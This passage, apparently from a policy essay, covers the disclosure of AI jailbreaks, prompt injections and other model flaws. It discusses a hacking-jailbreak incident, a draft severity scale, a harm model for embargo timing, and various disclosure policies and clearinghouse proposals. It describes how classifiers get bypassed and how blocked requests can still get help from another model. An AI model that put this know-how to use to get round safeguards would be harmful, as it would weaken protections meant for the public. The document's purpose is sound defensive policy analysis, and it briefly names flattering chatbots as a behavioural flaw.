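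The fix was ready within 18 days of the order, much sooner than the usual 90-day embargo would have required. But it only blocks the request, and Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who only wanted the results in Amazon's report could therefore still get much the same help from Opus 4.8.

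The classifier does more good if the same wording could also have led Fable 5 to reveal flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic found no sign of this in the report. It still makes some sense to block the wording before someone discovers what else it can do, as long as the inconvenience to ordinary users is small.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but has not said how many more. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this was exactly the damage the earlier article had predicted. Smaller organisations may suffer most, because they are unlikely to qualify for Mythos 5 and cannot avoid the blocks. Without figures on wrongly blocked requests, it is hard to tell how much the classifier hinders defenders.

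### A scale for severity

During the shutdown, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic hopes to provide one with Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks. The scale has four axes, and Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
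|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | The model does nearly all the work |
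| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or almost anyone could find it |

The sum of the four scores gives a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known the technique is.

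The homework tutor is a harmless example for trying out the scoring, though the real scale is only for hacking. The example assumes that every axis runs from 0 to 4. Suppose a pupil spends months finding a complicated way to make the tutor reveal answers, and tells only the developer. The answers are slightly more useful than a textbook, so the capability gain is 1. The trick works in most subjects and on the first attempt.

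| Axis | While secret | After the pupil posts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 1 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

The post adds four points although the tutor behaves as before. Whether this raises the level depends on how close the first total was to the next threshold. If the trick were obvious to any pupil, discoverability would be 4 from the start and posting it would add no points. If all the answers were already printed at the back of the textbook, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would stay at CJS-0.

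Amazon's technique probably belongs with that last example, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. It would have scored highly for discoverability even before publication, because programmers routinely ask models to fix code. The government might have given it a higher score for capability gain, so a shared scale would not have ended the argument, but the scale would at least have pointed both sides to a question they could test.

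The scoring gives a researcher whose report goes unanswered an incentive to publish, because a developer that follows the scale will treat a technique as more urgent once it is public. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. The higher score fairly reflects the danger, since publication gives more attackers the technique. But developers could remove much of the incentive by also setting a deadline for responding to private reports.

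Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one if a fix is unlikely soon because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model. It can also do so if the jailbreak has revealed an especially dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if it becomes worse when combined with another open finding.

Raising the rating when no fix is near makes the developer prioritize its hardest problems. It also means a jailbreak may get its highest rating when publication would do the most lasting harm. A researcher might see a "critical" rating as a reason to warn the public immediately, while the developer sees it as a reason for a longer embargo. The draft does not set embargo lengths, so they would still have to negotiate one.

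Developers also have difficulty judging how secret a jailbreak is. A developer may know that one finder is trustworthy, but it cannot know whether someone else has the same technique. When Pliny and Barton-Cooper independently found similar jailbreaks, neither could have guaranteed that the other would keep theirs secret.

### Whom to tell first

Amazon followed the usual order and told Anthropic first, but it told the government soon afterwards, before there was a fix. The response was very fast but much broader than the problem, since customers who had never asked Fable 5 about security also lost access.

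When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day and users kept access to the product. CAISI already had a working relationship with OpenAI, whereas Amazon's finding reached the Treasury Secretary by phone. A researcher who thinks a jailbreak is dangerous enough to involve the government would do better to start with a technical agency.

Few researchers could follow Amazon's example. Barton-Cooper reported that a model had given guidance on a chemical weapon and got an automatic reply. Amazon reported that a model would repair insecure code, and the government acted within about a day. The sender's connections seem to have mattered at least as much as the contents of the report, although the comparison is imperfect because the cases involved different companies and models with different abilities.

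The government may now learn of a finding even if the researcher tells only the developer. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test its new safeguards. It had also shown Amazon's report to Moussouris, an outside expert whom officials distrusted. Researchers who care where their findings go may want to ask who will see them before sending the full details.

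The episode may also discourage some people from disclosing anything. In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing the political climate. Without the method, outsiders could not check the claim, and unless Pliny informed the developer privately, the developer lacked the details needed to fix the flaw. Withholding the method was safer for the public than posting a working attack on a model with strong hacking skills. A private report would have been better still, if Pliny had trusted the developer and the government to handle it sensibly.

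For most researchers, the developer is still the right first contact, because only the developer can change the safeguards. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, researchers should tell all of those companies at the same time. The June dispute also suggests that reports would be more useful if researchers ran the same test on older and rival models to find out whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything new. These comparisons may take a few days, but researchers can send the first warning before finishing them.

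## Disclosure rules for flaws that cannot be fully fixed

In software, the public usually gets a patch when it learns of a vulnerability. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until there is one. For many jailbreaks and prompt injections, developers have only partial remedies. A finder who applies a software disclosure deadline to such a flaw may publish an attack that keeps working for as long as people use the model. But if finders never publish, developers can ignore their reports and the public doesn't learn of the danger.

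### The harm model with no fix

The harm model for software embargoes can be rerun without a fix. As before, *p(t)* is the chance that attackers have found a secret flaw by day *t*, and *r* is their daily chance of finding it. They do *h* units of harm a day while it is secret. Publication raises this to *H*, less the share *u* that warned users avoid. Since no fix will end the harm, the finder can compare one more day of secrecy with one more day of publicity. Publication lowers the harm only when

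*(1 − u) × H < p(t) × h*

With the values used for software (*r* = 0.001, *h* = 1, *H* = 5), there is a 31% chance that attackers know about the flaw after a year, so the expected harm from secrecy is 0.31 units a day. Publication would be better at that point only if warned users avoided more than about 94% of the harm it would otherwise cause.

Some AI flaws are much easier to find. The bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple, public techniques.

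Suppose that attackers need only 50 days on average to find a flaw (*r* = 0.02), and that publication adds only a fifth to the harm they could do with it in secret (*H* = 1.2). If the flaw is a prompt injection and users can avoid 40% of the harm by switching off a feature, publication causes 0.72 units of harm a day. The expected daily harm under secrecy is lower at first but passes 0.72 on about day 64, so the finder should wait until then to publish.

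For most jailbreaks *u* is zero, because the public has nothing to switch off. Publication then causes 1.2 units of harm a day and secrecy never causes more than 1, so by this comparison alone the finder should never publish. The table gives the total harm over a year, assuming the developer replaces the model at the end of the year with one that does not have the flaw.

| Publication | Users avoid 40% of the harm | Users avoid none |
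|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 263 | 438 |
| Day 60 | 245 | 391 |
| Day 90 | 246 | 378 |
| Never | 315 | 315 |

When users can protect themselves, the exact deadline hardly matters, but permanent secrecy is the worst choice. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* reports that the agencies made a related point in joint guidance on software: "long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk". When users can't protect themselves, every extra day of secrecy helps a little.

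### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the pressure that publication puts on developers. In the jailbreak column, publishing on day 60 does 76 more units of harm than staying silent. The two would do equal harm if publication led the developer to replace the AI model about 63 days sooner. A developer could easily add a filter that much sooner, but is less likely to finish training a new AI model two months early.

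Publication can also improve later models, because other researchers can study the attack and test new defences against it. Most of that benefit comes after the year in the table, and it can extend to other companies. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a paper on a method for defeating classifiers, argues that defenders well outside jailbreak research should know about this class of attack. Lawmakers also need to know that safeguards fail, though a finder can brief them privately.

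The model's most important simplification is that the finder publishes either everything or nothing. The team behind the boundary-point attack instead published a paper that leaves out significant details of the algorithm, and they released no code or attack prompts. They described the attack as exploiting fundamental properties of classifiers, so no patch would remove it. They told the two companies whose systems they had tested at least six weeks before publishing, and both reproduced the attack with UK AISI and began work on mitigations.

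If a paper like this helps attackers search for the jailbreak without giving it to them, doubling *r* from day 60, the year's harm is about 323 units, only 8 more than with permanent secrecy. The paper would offset that extra harm if it led the developer to replace the model eight days sooner, whereas a paper that includes the method would need to bring replacement forward by 63 days. This advantage disappears if attackers can quickly reconstruct the method from the description.

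Permanent secrecy also requires that nobody else disclose the flaw. The security company Preamble told OpenAI about prompt injection on 3 May 2022. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says that there was no quick fix, and that the flaw still existed months later when other researchers found it and the news spread on Twitter. An immediate public warning would have given programmers a few more months to think before they connected language models to people's mailboxes. This probably wouldn't have changed much, since companies built such products even after the news was out.

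### What counts as a fix

Some organisations have begun to write disclosure rules specifically for AI. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. For a vulnerability in a publicly available system, Transluce generally tells the developer first and waits no longer than 60 days before publishing. The two can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the vulnerability.

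Transluce counts something as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Yet its examples include universal jailbreaks, which developers can often block one at a time but cannot rule out. Transluce probably intends an updated classifier to count as a fix, which would put universal jailbreaks under the 60-day rule. Otherwise, it would have to decide case by case whether to warn the developer at all, even though a universal jailbreak may be far more dangerous than a flaw that can be fully fixed.

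When the 60 days end, Transluce may still withhold anything that would foreseeably do more harm than good if published, such as details that help someone make a biological weapon. It cites flaws in open-weight models as a case where this matters most. It may also withhold some attack prompts to check later whether the developer solved the broader problem or only blocked the published examples.

Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation and poor responses to users in distress. Before deciding whether to give a developer advance notice, Transluce considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. The harm model supports treating these flaws differently. A chatbot that flatters its users is already harming them, and publication gives attackers little they can use. *H* is then no larger than *h*, *p(t)* is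 1 from the start, and publication reduces harm immediately if even a few users switch to a better product.

Transluce may give no notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a record of retaliating against researchers. This encourages developers to adopt decent policies. But skipping the notice for a dangerous jailbreak would mainly harm the public, so Transluce would do better to warn even a hostile developer, anonymously if necessary.

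The policy also implements AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Transluce says the standard requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. Evaluators could presumably meet this requirement with quite different deadlines, but outsiders can check whether each one met its own.

In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security company Mindgard says a fix can be a filter, a change to the model's standing instructions or a redesign of the system around it. Mindgard judges a fix by how well it holds up, and may keep a case open if a simple change of wording gets past the defence. The retrained classifier that Peng and colleagues studied would probably pass this test, but their pattern filter would not.

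Mindgard also takes retraining into account when a developer asks for more time, provided that the developer protects users with filters in the meantime. Extensions generally last up to 30 days, and Mindgard can renew them if work continues. This suits AI better than a single deadline because the developer has to add filters quickly but can take longer to retrain the model.

Mindgard's policy gives two different deadlines. One passage sets the deadline at 90 days after Mindgard first tries to contact the developer, and another commits Mindgard to publishing 30 days after the first report. The difference may not matter for a classifier update, but a developer planning to retrain a model needs to know which date applies.

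### Listing the flaws that will stay

Cattell and colleagues propose a different solution in their Coordinated Flaw Disclosure framework. Each developer would publish a detailed model card, a document that describes what a system is for and where it fails. The card would list known flaws that the developer cannot or does not intend to fix within the next year. Reports about those flaws would be out of scope, so there would be no reason to embargo them while waiting for a fix.

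For any other flaw, a finder would send examples to the developer, who would check them against the card and accept or reject the report. The finder could appeal a rejection to an independent panel. If the developer's defence relied on confidential data, the panel could review it without showing the finder. Once the developer accepted a flaw, an automatic system would retest it periodically, since a problem solved in one version may return in the next.

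A public list helps customers choose a product, but it can help attackers too. One sample entry says that a malware detector is vulnerable to "packing" (compressing or scrambling a program file) and that the developer has no plans to address this. Both a hospital choosing a detector and someone writing malware would want to know that. An entry for a jailbreak could say that the safeguards against some type of request are unreliable, without explaining how to get past them.

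Developers could also abuse the list. A company that listed "jailbreaks" on its card would exclude all jailbreak reports, even for jailbreaks it could quickly block. The panel offers some protection, because it could recommend publishing an out-of-scope flaw that affects a common use of the model. But the proposed steps have no time limits, so a slow developer could still delay the process. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* acknowledges that the process was mostly untested when Cattell and colleagues published it. A later public event for attacking AI models tested parts of it.

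British agencies have focused on what developers should do before they invite reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI on programmes for reporting jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. A developer should define what it wants tested, deal with the weaknesses it can find itself, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe adds that a company needs mature security management first, or it may mishandle the reports.

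None of this sets an embargo. The agencies left open how developers should mitigate the weaknesses, how public the programmes should be, and how companies should cooperate when an attack works on several models. It was reasonable to start with the basics, since 90 days' notice helps only if someone at the company reads the report.

### Benchmarks and open-weight models

When researchers publish tests of many models at once, there may be no single flaw to report, and if the models are open-weight, no developer can repair the copies already in use. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried 11 known types of attack on eight open-weight models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. On average, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

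Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic outcome. They published each model's overall grade and the average result across all eight models for each type of harm. They withheld the attack prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. They also withheld each model's results by type of harm, so a reader can't look up which model is easiest to misuse for weapons.

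Withholding prompts protects the benchmark as well as the public. If developers trained their models on published prompts, scores would improve even if the models were just as weak against new wording. Withholding the prompts also means outsiders have to trust results they can't reproduce. Maple and colleagues keep the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, but at publication the only review they could report was a member organisation's check of the attack code.

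Publishing more detail can sometimes protect people. Child-safety experts told the team that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The team expects to publish them once it can attach reliable margins of error. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish more than averages. The difference makes sense because child-safety organisations can act on results for each model, while a ranking of models by how readily they help with weapons would be useful mainly to attackers.

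Maple and colleagues also suggest that researchers could get credit without publishing a method by depositing a dated copy of the full evidence in a secure archive. A reviewer could later confirm who found what and when, so researchers could withhold a dangerous prompt without fear that someone else would claim the discovery. But the archive would have to be very secure, and a hiring committee would have to value work it couldn't read.

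### Reaching every affected developer

Someone who finds a weakness may need to warn several companies about it. In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a shared centre to coordinate AI disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the idea to a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted standard report forms, more disclosure programmes and better ways to share reports. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, called the proposed centre "brilliant", though it stands to gain if more companies accept reports.

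FLARE-AI, a website released in July 2026, puts part of the proposal into practice. A finder fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and gets a report that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report or have the site send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. When the finder names a model, the site suggests whom to notify.

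FLARE-AI sets no embargo, so the timing of disclosure can also depend on who receives the report. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts review reports and can contact other affected companies, assign CVE numbers and publish notices. A finder who wants to keep a jailbreak secret beyond CERT/CC's usual 45 days should agree on a disclosure date before sending the method. Companies also want to know whether a finder has already published or is about to, but Longpre and colleagues found that only two of the 12 reporting systems they compared, CERT/CC's and Google's, included this question.

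Images of child sexual abuse need special treatment, because it can be illegal even to possess or send the evidence. FLARE-AI includes a question about this at the start and directs the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Only one of the other reporting systems gave such guidance.

Developers could also warn each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. This could be especially valuable when no permanent fix exists, since one company's examples can help the others train their classifiers. But there are no public figures on how often members use it, so a finder should still contact each company directly.

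The rules differ most in what ends the wait and in who else hears about the flaw.

| Rules | What starts the clock | What ends or extends the wait | Who else learns of the flaw | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, security flaws | Notice to the developer | 60 days, or longer by agreement | Possibly other affected developers and hosts | Hazardous details and some test prompts |
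| Transluce, behavioural flaws | Nothing fixed | A case-by-case decision | Possibly companies that host the system | Hazardous or private details |
| AEF-1 | Set by each evaluator | Set by each evaluator | Set by each evaluator | Set by each evaluator |
| Mindgard | First report or attempt at contact | 30 or 90 days, with extensions for progress | CERT/CC, if the developer doesn't respond | Decided case by case |
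| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Report to the developer | The developer's decision or the panel's, with no time limit | The panel, on appeal | The developer's confidential data |
| NCSC and AISI principles | Left to each programme | Left to each programme | An open question | An open question |
| CERT/CC | First attempt to contact the developer | Usually 45 days | Anyone trusted who can help | Details, until publication |
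| FLARE-AI | Nothing | Agreed between finder and recipients | Whoever the finder selects | Decided by finder and recipients |

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities and grade the jailbreaks on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also host examples for developers to train their classifiers on.

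After the embargo, the clearinghouse would pay finders from a developer-funded pool and help them publish under their own names. It would also publish figures on each model's jailbreaks and repair times. No company would make the final decision on how severe a flaw in its own product is.

Reports held by a clearinghouse could leak. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. The danger grows if flaws have no complete fix, because working attacks accumulate. A clearinghouse that receives ten reports a month would hold about 30 working attacks at any time if developers resolved each one in 90 days, but 240 after two years if none ever stopped working. It could reduce the risk by deleting working prompts once developers have copied them into their own tests, and keeping only a description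 and a digital fingerprint to prove who submitted what.

Fear of lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered. It could also keep developers out of a clearinghouse, because they could not easily deny receiving a dated report from an independent body. Companies care about liability. OpenAI, for example, testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit AI companies' liability for mass harm, though it retreated after public criticism. Lawmakers could encourage participation by protecting companies that respond promptly to reports, but not those that do nothing.

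After the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, developers may also worry that the government will hear of a flaw before they have a fix. A clearinghouse could ease this worry by testing rival models first and reporting to a technical agency such as CAISI. But if a jailbreak gives real help with weapons, governments have a good claim to know immediately, whatever the developer prefers.

Even a well-run clearinghouse would have less leverage than CERT/CC, which can put pressure on a slow vendor by publishing. If a clearinghouse held a working jailbreak for biological weapons, developers would know that it could never responsibly publish the method. It would have to set a deadline for disclosing something else, such as the fact that a named model had been vulnerable to a serious jailbreak for 90 days and the developer had not blocked it. This would embarrass the developer and tell attackers which model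 to try, but they would still have to find the jailbreak themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that such a body would help, particularly when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Even Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers, reports that companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs. An independent researcher has much less influence. The clearinghouse could start with grading and notification, and store working attacks only after showing it could protect them.

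### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed reporting deadlines on makers of software and connected devices since 11 September 2026. *Policy Pulse* explains that if attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, its manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure.

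Attacks trigger these deadlines, so a student's private report of a new jailbreak does not start them. The required reports go to the authorities through a common platform, not to the public. It is also uncertain how many AI flaws the law covers. A coding agent that customers install on their computers fits the description of a product better than a chatbot on its developer's website, and regulators may not treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

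Longpre and colleagues note that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Most flaws that researchers report have not yet hurt anyone, so they are not incidents. Sending a report through FLARE-AI does not satisfy either law, because the site does not format reports for regulators.

A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, comes closer to helping researchers. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, it requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear disclosure policy. The standard isn't a law, but regulators and large customers may come to expect companies to follow it. Companies that have no contact for security reports would then need to provide one.

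A US executive order of 2 June 2026 included plans for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Carnegie Mellon University describes federal plans to better coordinate finding, confirming and repairing AI vulnerabilities, and expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to be part of that process. A cybersecurity body might be a natural place to report an agent exploit, but it may lack the expertise to judge a jailbreak that helps with biology.

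### Deadlines and detail for each kind of flaw

When a flaw has no complete fix, the finder can set a date for announcing it and decide separately whether to release the method of exploiting it. The table applies this to the main kinds of flaw, assuming that the finder has warned every affected developer and that attackers are not already using the flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Does a fixed deadline help? | What the finder can publish |
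|---|---|---|
| Agent exploit that relies on an ordinary software bug | Yes, because the developer can usually repair the bug | Dates of exposure when the fix is ready, and full details soon afterwards |
| Prompt injection with only a partial fix | Yes, because users can switch off the feature | The risk and how to avoid it, with the working text held back while similar products are exposed |
| Jailbreak that adds little to what other tools offer | Yes, though the exact length matters little | The method, once developers have had time to update their classifiers |
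| Universal jailbreak that helps with weapons or serious hacking | Only for announcing that the problem exists | The affected models, the severity and whether the attack still works, but no method |
| Data extraction | Yes, for blocking the known attack | The method after the block, with examples that contain no private information |
| Model stealing | Yes, because the developer can restrict the interface | The method after the change, without the stolen parameters |
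| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Only for companies that host the model and can add filters | Overall results, without working attacks for dangerous requests |
| Harmful behaviour without an attacker, such as flattery | Rarely, because waiting prolongs the harm | Full results immediately, without users' private conversations |
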